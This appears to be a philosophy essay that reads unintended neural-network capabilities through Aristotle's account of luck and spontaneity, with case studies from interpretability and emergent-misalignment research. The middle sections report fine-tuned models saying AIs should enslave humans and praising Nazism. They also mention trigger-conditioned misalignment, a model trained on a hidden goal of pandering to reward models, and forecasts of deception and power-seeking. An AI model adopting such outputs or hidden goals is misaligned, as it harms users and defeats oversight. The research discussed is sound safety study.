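# Unintended capabilities of trained neural networks in Aristotle's account of luck and spontaneity

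## Aristotle's causes and how a neural network is trained

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers do not write those numbers in. They arrive at them by training, and a trained network often turns out to be able to do things that nobody set out to make it do. Aristotle, in *Physics* II.4–6, deals with a far older version of the puzzle: outcomes that look as if somebody had aimed at them, though nobody did. He puts them down to chance. Chance takes in both luck (*tuchê*), which occurs among the doings of agents who can choose, and spontaneity (*automaton*), the wider class, which includes luck and also covers animals and lifeless things. (The old translation by Hardie and Gaye has "chance" for *tuchê*. "Luck" is clearer, since it leaves "chance" free to cover both.)

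Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic, can add 36 and 59 to get 95 without writing out any steps. The company's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one version, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this with two paths working in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer and the other works out the last digit. If the first puts the sum somewhere in the nineties and the second ends it in 5, the answer must be 95. The researchers had considered two more ordinary explanations, that the network had memorised a huge addition table or that it used the column method children learn at school. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the 1, probably because that is how people explain sums in the text it learned from. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may come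 from the tool itself, so this account is incomplete.

Anthropic did not design Claude as a calculator. The company may well have hoped for correct sums, but nobody chose the two paths Claude uses to add, so the method is a clearer example of something undesigned than the ability itself. Yet a mechanism that adds looks like the work of someone who wanted adding done. Perhaps it is due to the developers' skill, since they made the network, or to the material, since the training text contains sums. It may also have just come out that way, without being due to either.

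### The four causes of a house

In *Physics* II.3, Aristotle says that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it, and he sorts the possible answers into four kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* likewise treats the four causes as four kinds of answer to a why-question. The material cause of a house is its bricks and timber, and the formal cause is the arrangement that makes them a house rather than a heap. The efficient cause, the source of the change, is the builder, and the final cause, what the house is for, is shelter. Bricks do not cause a house in the modern sense of the word, but any explanation of why the house stands, or why it burned, has to include what it is made of.

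For Aristotle, matter is always relative to what can be made from it. It is what a thing is made from, considered as able to take on or lose a form. Planks that are a sawyer's finished product, for example, are matter for the builder who uses them.

A single product has several causes at once. Aristotle says that the sculptor's art and the bronze are both causes of the statue, though not in the same way. So it would be a mistake to ask whether an ordinary product is due to the art or the matter. That question is worth asking only when the product has a feature that its maker did not intend.

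Aristotle also wants the most precise cause available. A man builds a house because he is a builder, and he can build as a builder because he has the art of building, so the art is the prior cause. Papandreou (2023) points out in *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics* that the most precise efficient cause of a house therefore makes no reference to what the builder happened to desire, believe or intend. She quotes the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which defines art (*technê*) as "a certain disposition, concerned with making, that reasons truly". Someone who has an art knows what the product is to be, how to make it, and why the procedure works, while someone with only experience generalises from past cases without knowing why.

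Papandreou argues, though, that the craftsman's intention is still a necessary condition for an artefact in the proper sense. Her counterexample is sawdust, which is in a way a product of the carpenter's art but is not an artefact. Not every unintended capability can be classed with sawdust, because a mechanism that performs addition looks like something somebody wanted, and sawdust does not. Because such capabilities resemble the results of purpose, Aristotle's chapters on chance are the place to look for an account of them.

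### How training works

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It computes these probabilities through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers in that arithmetic that training can change are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The weights start out random, so the model's output before training is gibberish.

Training then repeats one short cycle an enormous number of times:

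1. The program feeds the network a batch of text and records the probability it gives to the word that really comes next.
2. It turns that probability into an error. The usual measure is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.20 for the right word gives an error of about 1.61, and 0.50 gives about 0.69.
3. It works out, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. This set of slopes is the gradient.
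4. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error: new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope). With a weight of 0.300, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, the new weight is 0.298.

The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, in this case the prediction error. It has no term specific to arithmetic, and it is calculated the same way for a page containing "36 + 59 = 95" as for a page of gossip.

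The first and longest stage, pretraining, runs this cycle over a very broad collection of text and produces a base model, from which further training starts. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers usually fine-tune it, running much the same cycle on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In Aristotle's terms, the base model is like the sawyer's planks, which are the finished product of one stage and the matter for the next.

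In reinforcement learning, the error signal comes from scoring the model's whole answers, not from comparing its predictions with a correct next word. The update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. For example, if the model produces four answers to a problem and a checking program gives two of them a 1 and the other two a 0, the weights shift so that answers like the two that scored 1 become more likely. The scorer can be a program, a person, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to rate the first one's outputs. Unless the developers also score the steps leading to an answer, the update depends only on the answer's score, so any method that produces a high-scoring answer becomes more probable too.

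The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same text, objective and network layout but different seeds will end with different weights. With the same seed, developers can in principle repeat a run step for step, though parallel hardware introduces small differences.

Developers set the data, the objective, the architecture (the layout of layers and connections), the learning rate and the length of the training run. They do not pick the value of each weight, and the network's capabilities are in the weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors".

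The same work has an example small enough to inspect in full. OpenAI's researchers trained language models on Python code while forcing the vast majority of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron kept only a few connections and the models were easier to understand. In Python, a string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In one of these models, the researchers isolated the circuit that chooses the correct closing mark. Two neurons in the first layer detect a quotation mark and classify its type, and a later component copies the type forward to the end of the string. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. The researchers had chosen Python, the prediction objective and the sparsity, but nobody had written an instruction to remember which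 mark opened the string. OpenAI says that large parts of these models' computation remain unexplained, even though they are far smaller than commercial models.

Aristotle's example of a house maps onto training roughly as follows. The untrained network is the matter, which can take on many arrangements, and the arrangement of the trained weights is the form. The developers' skill, working through the training procedure, is the efficient cause. The end is harder to place, because it could be either what the developers want the network for or the low error or high reward that the procedure pushes towards. A builder's hammer, by contrast, has no target separate from the builder's. This mapping is a reconstruction, and the training data fit it awkwardly because they are partly like bricks and partly like a pattern to copy.

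It is also unclear how far training counts as an art by Aristotle's strict standard. Developers know that their procedure produces capable networks, but they know much less about why a given network does what it does, and Anthropic says it does not understand how models do most of the things they do. That sounds closer to experience than to art. But Papandreou notes that Aristotle also recognises looser arts. In medicine, for example, a doctor can do everything right and still lose the patient, because success depends partly on conditions outside the doctor's control. Training is probably more like medicine than housebuilding.

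### Three senses of "unintended"

People who call a capability unintended may mean that nobody aimed at it, that nobody foresaw it, or that nobody wanted it. Often only one or two of these are true.

Developers can foresee a result of training without aiming at it, and the easiest case is hallucination, in which a language model states something false in a confident tone. No developer aims at this, and nearly everyone dislikes it. But anyone who understands the training objective could have predicted it, because in pretraining the network must always give some guess for the next word. Anthropic concludes that this kind of training encourages made-up answers from the start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar forecast about something more serious, that training could produce an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power without anyone putting them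 there.

Researchers at Anthropic guessed that Claude wrote verse word by word without planning ahead, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, and they set out to show this. But for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", they found the concept "rabbit" already active before the second line began. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Even the researchers at the company that made Claude had not foreseen this ability to plan, though it was not unwelcome.

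"Not wanted" is the hardest of the three to define, because it depends on who is doing the wanting. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is good at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic says that it didn't train the model specifically for this, and that the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the ability as one of Anthropic's main reasons for choosing a restricted programme over a general release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found the model more capable than earlier ones, in tests where its staff directed the model to attack and gave it network access. These tests are independent evidence that the model has the ability, but the only evidence for how the ability arose is Anthropic's account. The improvements that help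 a model exploit flaws also help it repair them, so whether the skill is welcome depends on whether an attacker or a defender is using it.

A bad behaviour may also be intended. Anthropic describes a variant of Claude that its developers deliberately trained to pursue the hidden goal of pandering to reward models' biases, so that researchers could test whether their tools would expose it.

The first sense is the relevant one for Aristotle, because his account of chance depends on whether anything aimed at the outcome. An "unintended outcome" is therefore a capability or behaviour that no developer aimed at, whether or not anyone foresaw or welcomed it.

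### The opponents in *Physics* II.4

Before giving his own account, Aristotle sets out what other people say about chance, and each of their positions has a recognisable cousin in talk about neural networks. (The cousins are modern additions.)

Some deny that chance is real, arguing that everything we attribute to it has a definite cause. When a man goes to the market and unexpectedly meets somebody he wanted to see, they say, the cause is his wish to go and buy something, and there is no need to add chance as another cause. They add that none of the wise men of old listed chance among the causes. The argument is strong when applied to machine learning, since every weight in a network has a complete history of updates. On this view, a network learned to add because the gradient moved its weights that way, and no further explanation is needed.

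Aristotle replies to those who deny chance that people know each of these things has some cause, yet still say that some happen by chance and others do not. This difference needs explaining, and a list of prior causes does not explain it, because both sorts of event have them. The early physicists do not support the denial of chance either. Empedocles does not include chance among his causes, but he still appeals to it when he says that the air separated as it happened to at the time and that most of the parts of animals came about by chance.

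Scholars disagree about how much real indeterminacy this allows. In *Ab alio movetur*, Jordan (2016) rebuts several common arguments for reading Aristotle as an indeterminist and argues that he was a determinist. If that reading is right, a chance outcome can be fully determined by its causes, so something in a trained network could still count as chance even if the training run can be replayed from its seed.

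Others go to the opposite extreme and make spontaneity the cause of the heavens and of all the worlds. Aristotle does not name them, but commentators usually think he means the atomist Democritus. On their view, the vortex that sorted the universe into its present order arose spontaneously, while animals and plants come from nature or mind, since an olive comes from one kind of seed and a man from another. Aristotle objects that we see nothing happen spontaneously in the heavens, but see a good deal happen by chance among the things they exempt from it. A person who says that a network's ability "just emerged" from random starting weights risks the same mistake, at least where the ability appears reliably across training runs, because they are crediting the most regular feature of the result to accident.

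The last group accept that chance is a cause but hold it to be divine, mysterious and beyond human understanding. Aristotle mentions their view in one sentence and goes on to investigate chance without rebutting them. A similar modern argument would be that because developers cannot see how a network does something, nobody can say why it does it. Anthropic writes that a model's strategies are inscrutable to its developers when they first arise, but the work on addition and rhyme made two of those strategies partly understandable. The difficulty of understanding a network depends as much on the tools used to study it as on the network itself, and it does not indicate a special kind of cause.

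Writers on AI often draw on Aristotle, but mostly on virtue, knowledge and the nature of artefacts. *Examining Aristotle's Substance* (Cooper 2025), for instance, asks whether autonomous AI should change the line between artefacts and natural substances. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie 2025) seems to be the only paper on AI that discusses his account of luck and spontaneity, and it does so in a few paragraphs. Most verdicts on whether a particular capability is chance in Aristotle's sense are therefore reconstructions from his text, with no scholarly literature yet to check them against.

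## What makes a cause incidental

We can describe the cause of a statue by the Greek sculptor Polyclitus as "a sculptor" or as "Polyclitus". In *Physics* II.3, Aristotle treats the sculptor as the proper cause, meaning the cause under the description that explains the effect, because making statues is what sculptors do. Polyclitus is an incidental cause because he counts as a cause only in that the sculptor happened to be Polyclitus.

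Some incidental causes are closer to the proper cause than others. Polyclitus is a man and a man is an animal, so somebody could say that an animal caused the statue. "A pale man" and "a musical man" are more remote. In *Physics* II.5, a builder's skill in housebuilding is the proper cause of the house, while his being pale or musical is incidental. Aristotle adds that the proper cause is determinate but that incidental causes have no limit, since one person has innumerable attributes. But some incidental causes are more relevant to the effect than others. Aristotle says that fresh air or the sun's heat might be the incidental cause of somebody's health, but a haircut could not.

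A training run also has innumerable attributes. If it started on a Tuesday, it is true that the Tuesday run produced the model, but nobody would offer that as an explanation. Incidental descriptions mislead people when they look relevant, and it can take an experiment to find out that such a description is only incidental.

### Coincidence in the effect

With Polyclitus and the musical builder, the coincidence is on the side of the cause. Something goes along with the proper cause and borrows its title. But an effect also has attributes that merely go along with it, and the parallel chapter of the *Metaphysics*, V.2, speaks outright of "accidental effects". ("Accidental" and "incidental" translate the same Greek phrase.)

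Aristotle gives the fullest examples in *Metaphysics* VI.2. A builder makes a house that may please some people, harm others and be useful to still others, but he does not produce all of these attributes in making the house. A confectioner who aims only at giving pleasure happens to make something wholesome. Aristotle says that the confectioner produces the health in a sense, but not without qualification, because his art is not what makes the food wholesome.

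Redescribing the cause can help tell the two kinds of coincidence apart. Replacing "Polyclitus" with "the sculptor" turns a bad explanation of the statue into a good one, so the coincidence was in the cause. But if a neighbour hates the new house because it blocks his light, no better description of the builder's skill will explain the hatred, because the skill produced a house and the hatred was incidental to it.

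Most unintended capabilities look at first like coincidences in the effect. The developers' skill produces a network that does well on the training objective, and the network turns out to do something else too. If Claude Mythos Preview's ability to attack software was a by-product of general improvement, as Anthropic says, its developers are roughly in the confectioner's position. Calling the case incidental is a reconstruction, and it would fail if the training required that ability. But a case can involve both kinds of coincidence, depending on how people describe the training.

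### Treasure and triangles

Aristotle distinguishes two senses of "accident" in *Metaphysics* V.30, and unintended capabilities need not all be accidents in the sense he discusses in VI.2. There he says that no art corresponds to accidental results and no science deals with them, and he traces them to matter, which can turn out otherwise than it usually does. If every unintended capability were an accident of this kind, then on his account no science could deal with them.

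In the first sense, an accident is something that belongs to a thing neither necessarily nor usually. A man digging a hole for a plant finds treasure, which people who plant things do not usually find. Aristotle's other example is a man who arrives at the island of Aegina without meaning to, because a storm drove him off course or pirates captured him. An accident in this sense can still have a cause. Here the cause is the storm or the pirates, which lie outside the man and his plans.

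In the second sense, an accident belongs to a thing because of what the thing is, but is not part of its definition. For example, the angles of every triangle always add up to two right angles (180 degrees). The definition of a triangle as "a figure with three straight sides" does not include this property, but anyone who understands the definition and knows some geometry can prove it.

People who call a capability an accident usually mean that it was like finding the treasure by chance. Some unintended outcomes are more like the angle sum of a triangle. Hallucination, for example, follows from the training objective. The comparison isn't exact, because developers can reduce hallucination but nobody can reduce the sum of a triangle's angles. Surprise doesn't settle which sense of "accident" applies, because a child who measures a few triangles before learning any geometry may find the constant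 sum astonishing.

### Whether an incidental cause causes anything

Most scholars think that incidental causes bring about their effects but are deficient in some other way. Some say that they fail to explain the effect, others that they fail to produce it always or for the most part. David Charles gives the reasoning behind the first view, which is that a cause does what it does however anyone describes it. If the sculptor's work produced the statue, and the sculptor is Polyclitus, then Polyclitus produced the statue, and we just learn less about why from his name. R. J. Hankinson even says that someone who only wants to point out the cause may call the sculptor "the man in the beret".

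In *Aristotle on Accidental Causation*, Tyler Huismann (2016) argues that incidental causes are causally inert, a subject he returns to in a Cambridge University Press book with the same title (Huismann 2024). He claims that an incidental cause does not produce the proper effect, so Polyclitus, as Polyclitus, makes no statue. He also claims that a proper cause does not produce the incidental effects, so the builder does not produce the pleasure that people take in the house. Both claims are relative to a particular effect. Being pale, for instance, contributes nothing to a house, but it does cause people to see something pale.

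Part of the evidence is in *Physics* II.5, where Aristotle says that luck is strictly the cause of nothing and gives the example of a builder who also plays the flute. An opponent can answer that "strictly" leaves room for luck to be a cause in a looser sense. Huismann replies that Aristotle excludes a triangle's angle sum from what it is to be a triangle without adding any such qualifier. This argument seems weaker than the others, since a point about definition may not carry over to builders and sculptors.

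The house passage supports him better, though how well depends on the translation. In W. D. Ross's version, the science of building "does not aim at producing" the pleasure or the harm, which leaves open that it produces them anyway. In Christopher Kirwan's, which Huismann quotes, the art "is not productive of any of those things". Kirwan's is closer to the Greek, because the adjective *poiētikē* comes from the ordinary verb for making and doesn't refer to aims.

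The biggest difficulty for Huismann is *Physics* II.3, where Aristotle lists the incidental as one of the modes of causation and says that Polyclitus is in one way the cause of a statue. Huismann's answer depends on how the adjective "incidental" works. A red book is a book, but a forged banknote isn't a banknote. If "incidental" works like "forged", then Polyclitus can be an incidental cause of the statue without being a cause of it. Aristotle makes a parallel claim in the *Posterior Analytics*, that people who know only incidentally that a thing exists do not even know that it exists. Huismann also finds a predecessor in Ross, who wrote in his 1936 commentary that an incidental cause causes only in a manner of speaking.

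The confectioner is a good test of the two readings. Aristotle doesn't say what made the sweet wholesome, so suppose it contained honey and soothed a sore throat. On the usual reading, the confectioner soothed the throat because he put the honey in, but calling him a "confectioner" doesn't help explain what the honey did. Huismann holds that a cause, strictly speaking, must be both necessary and sufficient for its effect and include nothing irrelevant to it. The art of confectionery isn't sufficient, because a confectioner can make a good sweet without honey, and that sweet wouldn't soothe the throat. Nor is it necessary, since a spoonful of honey from the jar would work too. On this reading, we should look for the cause in the honey instead.

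Common sense favours the usual reading, because it would be odd to tell the patient that the confectioner had no part in the cure. Huismann can grant that he had a part in it, as the person who supplied the honey. The two sides disagree about whether the man is a cause however he is described, or only when he is described in the right way. They agree that his art does not explain the cure, and if they followed Aristotle's rule to look for the most precise cause, both would name the honey. Huismann's reading fits the house passage better than the usual reading does, but it fits *Physics* II.3 less well.

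### Insecure code and harmful answers

The same question comes up about a real training run in research on emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with human values, and the misalignment is emergent, in this usage, when training on one narrow task produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and his colleagues found the effect by accident and first reported it in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the journal version in *Nature*, summarises that study and adds new experiments.

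The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each one, a user asks for help with some code, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security hole, without mentioning the hole. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on tasks it had not seen, as the researchers expected. They also tested it on open-ended questions unrelated to security, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Some of these answers claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and some praised Nazi ideology.

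The size of the effect varies widely between models. It reached about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and was almost absent in the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. These percentages depend on how the researchers measured them. The eight main questions were a selected set, and according to the article's supplement, GPT-4o itself scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. Answers below 30 counted as misaligned, and the researchers left out answers that GPT-4o judged incoherent. So 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary conversation.

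The researchers set out to produce a model that writes insecure code, and they did. The model also gave hostile answers to other questions. In Aristotle's terms, those answers are a coincidence in the effect, like the harm a house does to some people, at least as long as we describe the training as "fine-tuning on insecure code".

### What the teaching control isolates

Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of model for comparison, and none showed similar misalignment. The first learned from very similar tasks with secure code. The second learned to stop refusing harmful requests, which researchers call jailbreak fine-tuning. The third learned from the same insecure code, but in these examples the user explicitly asked for the vulnerabilities, for instance to use them in teaching.

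The teaching control is the most informative, because only the request around the insecure code changes. If the code were enough to produce the hostile answers, it should have produced them here too. An experiment with number sequences shows that code isn't necessary either. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. Its continuations often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences. It too became misaligned, most strongly when the questions were formatted like the training data. Sequences that GPT-4o had produced without the instruction, or when told to be helpful, led to little or no misalignment. Other groups have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, at rates of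 up to 40%.

By Huismann's standard, then, "insecure code" fails in two ways as a cause of the hostile answers. It is related to them roughly as Polyclitus is to the statue. The coincidence is now in the cause as well, since the training data fit two descriptions and the one people naturally use is incidental.

Betley and colleagues suggest that a better description involves intent. An assistant acts against someone when it secretly adds a security hole to their program, but not when it gives the same code to a teacher. Their current best explanation is that the model infers a malicious intention behind the training data and generalises it to other contexts. They add that this would be surprisingly advanced reasoning for a weak model, which fits the near absence of the effect in small models.

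But the teaching control does not prove this by itself. The new request changes the apparent intent, but it also lets the model learn to write insecure code only when somebody asks for it. The test questions never ask for insecure code, so a model that had learned this condition would answer them normally whether or not intent mattered. Models can learn such conditions, since the researchers also trained some that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a specific word. The control is therefore strong evidence that the code is not the proper cause, but weaker evidence that malicious intent is.

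The code is more relevant to the hostility than a haircut is to health. When asked for answers in the form of Python strings, every insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers, including some that had shown no effect with the plain questions. Code seems to influence when the hostility appears, but it doesn't explain why the model is hostile.

Betley and colleagues write that fine-tuning on insecure code caused the hostile answers. On the usual reading of Aristotle they are right, because that run of training produced the answers. On Huismann's reading the statement is strictly false, since some other feature of the same examples produced them. His stricter standard is useful for someone trying to prevent the behaviour, because a developer who took "insecure code" for the cause would filter out bad code and leave in the bad medical advice.

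### What the fine-tuning strengthens

Later research looks for the cause inside the network. Much of it uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into many features that people can try to interpret. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the feature in GPT-4o that did most to steer the original model towards misalignment. In the pretraining text, this feature activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". It also activates on jailbreak prompts meant to change the assistant's character.

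If that account is right, the fine-tuning strengthened a pattern that the model already had from pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a direct test. It identifies a small group of directions in the activations that were common to four unrelated areas of training data and were present in the model before any fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they were added to a model that had not had the fine-tuning, misalignment rose with the amount added, up to 45.4%. Removing them from the weight gradient instead had no effect.

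That comes close to what Huismann requires of a proper cause, because removing the persona removes the effect, and adding the persona alone produces it. But even the largest dose left more than half of the answers unaffected, so the persona is sufficient only in a loose sense. The persona and the training data are compatible explanations, since the data strengthen the persona and the persona shapes the answers. Similarly, Aristotle's builder builds in virtue of his art, and both he and the art count as causes.

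Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where persona features come from. By steering individual features in four open-weight models, they induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning a model on those human-written documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on instruction-response pairs synthesised from the same content did.

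Given that result, it seems to matter that the examples show someone responding to a request in the wrong spirit, because villainy in the training text is not enough. Together with the teaching control, this makes the best candidate for the proper cause something like training on responses in the character of someone who means harm. This description is a reconstruction, which the experiments support but did not test as a whole.

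A rival account explains the breadth by what the model loses. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) states in its subtitle that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". Aristotle allows for causes of this sort when he says that we blame a shipwreck on the absence of the pilot whose presence would have kept the ship safe, and here the pilot would be safety training. But Betley and colleagues also found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model that had no safety training to erode. The comparison needs care because this model answered everything with code after fine-tuning, so the researchers had to set their questions inside a small web program, which blurred the line between insecure code and a misaligned answer. Erosion may still add to the effect in commercial models, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause.

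As far as Betley and colleagues know, nobody had predicted emergent misalignment, which makes it sound like the treasure in the garden. Some later findings make it look more like the triangle. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task as well as the others while staying better aligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations by persona depend on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It compares representations instead, to see whether the generalisation is really "emergent" relative to the base model. If the base model already represents the narrow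 examples and the hostile answers as similar, then the broad misalignment follows from the nature of the model and the data, much as a triangle's angle sum follows from its having three straight sides. The comparison is imperfect, because the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, while the fine-tuned GPT-4o was misaligned in only about one answer in five.

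## How often an outcome must occur before it stops being chance

Aristotle ties chance to frequency, so his account should apply to a model that gives misaligned answers one time in five, which seems too often to be an accident but not often enough to be a rule. In *Physics* II.5, he observes that some things always come about in the same way and others do so for the most part, and that nobody calls luck the cause of either. Later in the chapter he adds that people are right to think good luck unstable, because nothing that comes from luck can happen always or for the most part.

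For Aristotle, a regular outcome can't be chance, but a rare one isn't necessarily chance. It is rare for the sun to go into eclipse while a man is in the bath, but this isn't luck, because nobody takes a bath to bring on an eclipse. Aristotle gives no percentage at which an outcome counts as happening "for the most part."

How often an outcome occurs depends on what we count. Betley and colleagues' figure of 20% is a share of answers, but we could instead count the training runs that produce a model that ever gives such answers. If nearly every run of the insecure-code training produced a model that was hostile about a fifth of the time, the tendency would be regular, even though any given answer would probably not be hostile.

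### Regular relative to what

The weather examples in *Physics* II.8 are the best clue to which occurrences Aristotle would count. He says that we put frequent rain down to coincidence in summer but not in winter, and heat down to coincidence in winter but not in the dog-days (the hottest weeks of the Greek summer). Averaging the rain over the whole year would hide this difference between seasons.

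In a 1991 paper on the phrase "always or for the most part", Lindsay Judson distinguishes absolute frequency from conditional frequency. As Grgić (2016) explains in *Aristotle's Teleological Luck*, absolute frequency is how often something happens, whatever else is going on, and conditional frequency is how often it happens given that something else does. Aristotle's example is a man collecting contributions for a feast who goes somewhere for another reason and happens to get the money there. Aristotle says this would not be luck if the man always or normally went there when collecting. On Judson's reading, then, luck depends on how often the man goes there when he is collecting, not on how often he goes there overall. A man who crosses the market every day on other business can still be lucky to get his money there.

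Kent Johnson, in *Luck and Good Fortune in the Eudemian Ethics*, ties the frequency condition to how the cause is described. On his reading, an event involves luck only under a description on which causes of that kind do not produce effects of that kind always or for the most part. Builders for the most part build houses and flute players do not, so when a man who is both builds a house, it is a matter of luck if he is described as a flute player but not if he is described as a builder.

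Grgić agrees that absolute frequency is the wrong measure, but he thinks conditional frequency is wrong too. Suppose a man decides to collect money on Aegina, where he has never been before, and gets it. Nobody would call this luck, though there are no earlier trips to count. And if someone often collects contributions and more than half of her successes are lucky, those successes are still lucky. Grgić concludes that "for the most part" refers to the normal pattern of human action, in which people reach their goals by means they have chosen for the purpose. Lucky successes don't fit that pattern, however many there are. James Lennox also denies that irregularity makes an event lucky. In a line Kent Johnson quotes, Lennox says that luck lacks "any essential connection between source of change and product of change".

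Judson could answer both of Grgić's cases. The frequency can concern what such a man would do if the occasion came up again, rather than how many trips he has made. And the woman's lucky successes each have a different cause, so no one kind of cause produces them for the most part. The two readings are also closer than they look, since Grgić, discussing natural events, says that heat and summer regularly go together because of what they are.

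The dispute affects what we can conclude from a count of training runs. If regularity is a sign of a connection between cause and effect, then an outcome's recurrence across runs is evidence of one, and a model trained only once can still have capabilities that are not chance. Grgić's account of human action would be less useful here. Nobody chooses a training run as the means to an unintended capability, so every such capability would fall outside his pattern and the regularity condition would exclude nothing. His account of natural events suits training better.

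### People who are lucky all the time

In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle considers why some people keep succeeding although they are not clever. Monte Ransome Johnson reconstructs the argument in *Luck in Aristotle's Physics and Ethics*. These people don't succeed by intelligence, because they cannot explain why what they do works. Nor does a god look after them, since it would be absurd for a god to love them in particular. The remaining explanation is nature, but nature produces its effects always or for the most part, and luck does the opposite. So somebody who succeeds because of the kind of person he is has "not good luck but something like a good nature".

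Aristotle compares the consistently lucky man to a blue-eyed man who sees badly. Monte Johnson finds the biology behind this in the *Generation of Animals*, where Aristotle says that blue eyes contain less liquid than dark ones and see worse in daylight. The biology is wrong, but Aristotle wants an explanation of this kind, in which the man sees badly every day because of how his eyes are made. He also compares the lucky man to people who sing well but can't teach singing. In the same way, some people desire the right thing at the right time without reasoning their way to it.

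Aristotle also asks whether someone could have a long run of luck, as dice might keep coming up high. He denies that there can be a science of luck, because then some people would have learned to be lucky. Kent Johnson says that lasting good fortune by luck is about as likely as rolling dice for a lifetime and getting only sixes.

Monte Johnson argues that this is consistent with the *Physics*, although the *Eudemian Ethics* also says that luck exists and is a cause. On his reading, the two works agree because people apply the word "lucky" to two groups. Some have good natural desires and succeed continually. Others get more than they aimed at on a particular occasion, and might just as easily have got less. Only the second group owes its success to luck. Aristotle concludes that his argument shows only that luck does not cause everything people attribute to it, not that it causes nothing.

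The way Claude adds numbers resembles the untaught singing. Claude relies on a mechanism in its weights but describes a different method when asked how it adds. Because that mechanism produces its correct answers, they are no more lucky than the singer's notes. But Aristotle goes on to ask whether luck might cause someone to have the right desires in the first place, and Monte Johnson thinks Aristotle never fully solves this problem. Even if a man's nature explains his success, he did nothing to get that nature. Philosophers now call this constitutive luck.

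Whether a network acquired an ability by chance depends on whether the same training would produce it again. If it would not, the proper word is "spontaneity", not "luck". Even an ability that is perfectly reliable in one model may be a chance product of the training method. Developers can check by repeating the training run, whereas a man can't be born a second time to see whether his desires turn out well again.

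### Which runs to count

Suppose a developer trains a small language model 20 times, changing only the random seed and keeping the data, objective, architecture and other settings the same. In 2 of the 20 runs, the model can solve anagrams, although she never aimed for this. She then trains a much larger model in the same way, again with 20 seeds, and it can solve anagrams in 19 of the 20 runs.

The ability occurs in 10% of runs with the small recipe, so relative to that recipe it passes this part of Aristotle's test for chance. It is not chance relative to the large recipe, where it occurs in 95% of runs. Twenty runs per recipe is a small sample, but it is enough to tell whether each rate is above or below one half. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 32% for the small model and about 75% to nearly 100% for the large one.

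The developer should count the two model sizes separately, because size matters here as the season does in Aristotle's weather examples. If she pools them, she gets 21 successes in 40 runs, or 52.5%, which is not the rate for either size. That figure depends on her decision to train equal numbers of each, and it would have been lower with 30 small runs and 10 large ones. A reader who takes "for the most part" to mean "more than half" would also have to call the ability regular in all 40 runs, including the two small models that happened to get it.

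She could also make the class too narrow. If she repeats one of the two successful small runs with its original seed, it should succeed every time. Counted that way, every outcome of training happens always, and nothing is chance. If the seed was 7, "this recipe with seed 7" picks out a run that works, but the number 7 has no general connection to anagrams. It is only a label for a long list of random starting values and choices, and it would produce different ones in a network with a different layout.

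Even the list may not be a stable description. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) quotes a 2021 finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth can have the same effect as choosing all the starting weights again. Still, a researcher might find that the two successful starts had something in common, such as a pattern in the early layers. If small models that started with this pattern nearly always learned anagrams, the ability would be regular under that better description, and the developer could produce it on purpose.

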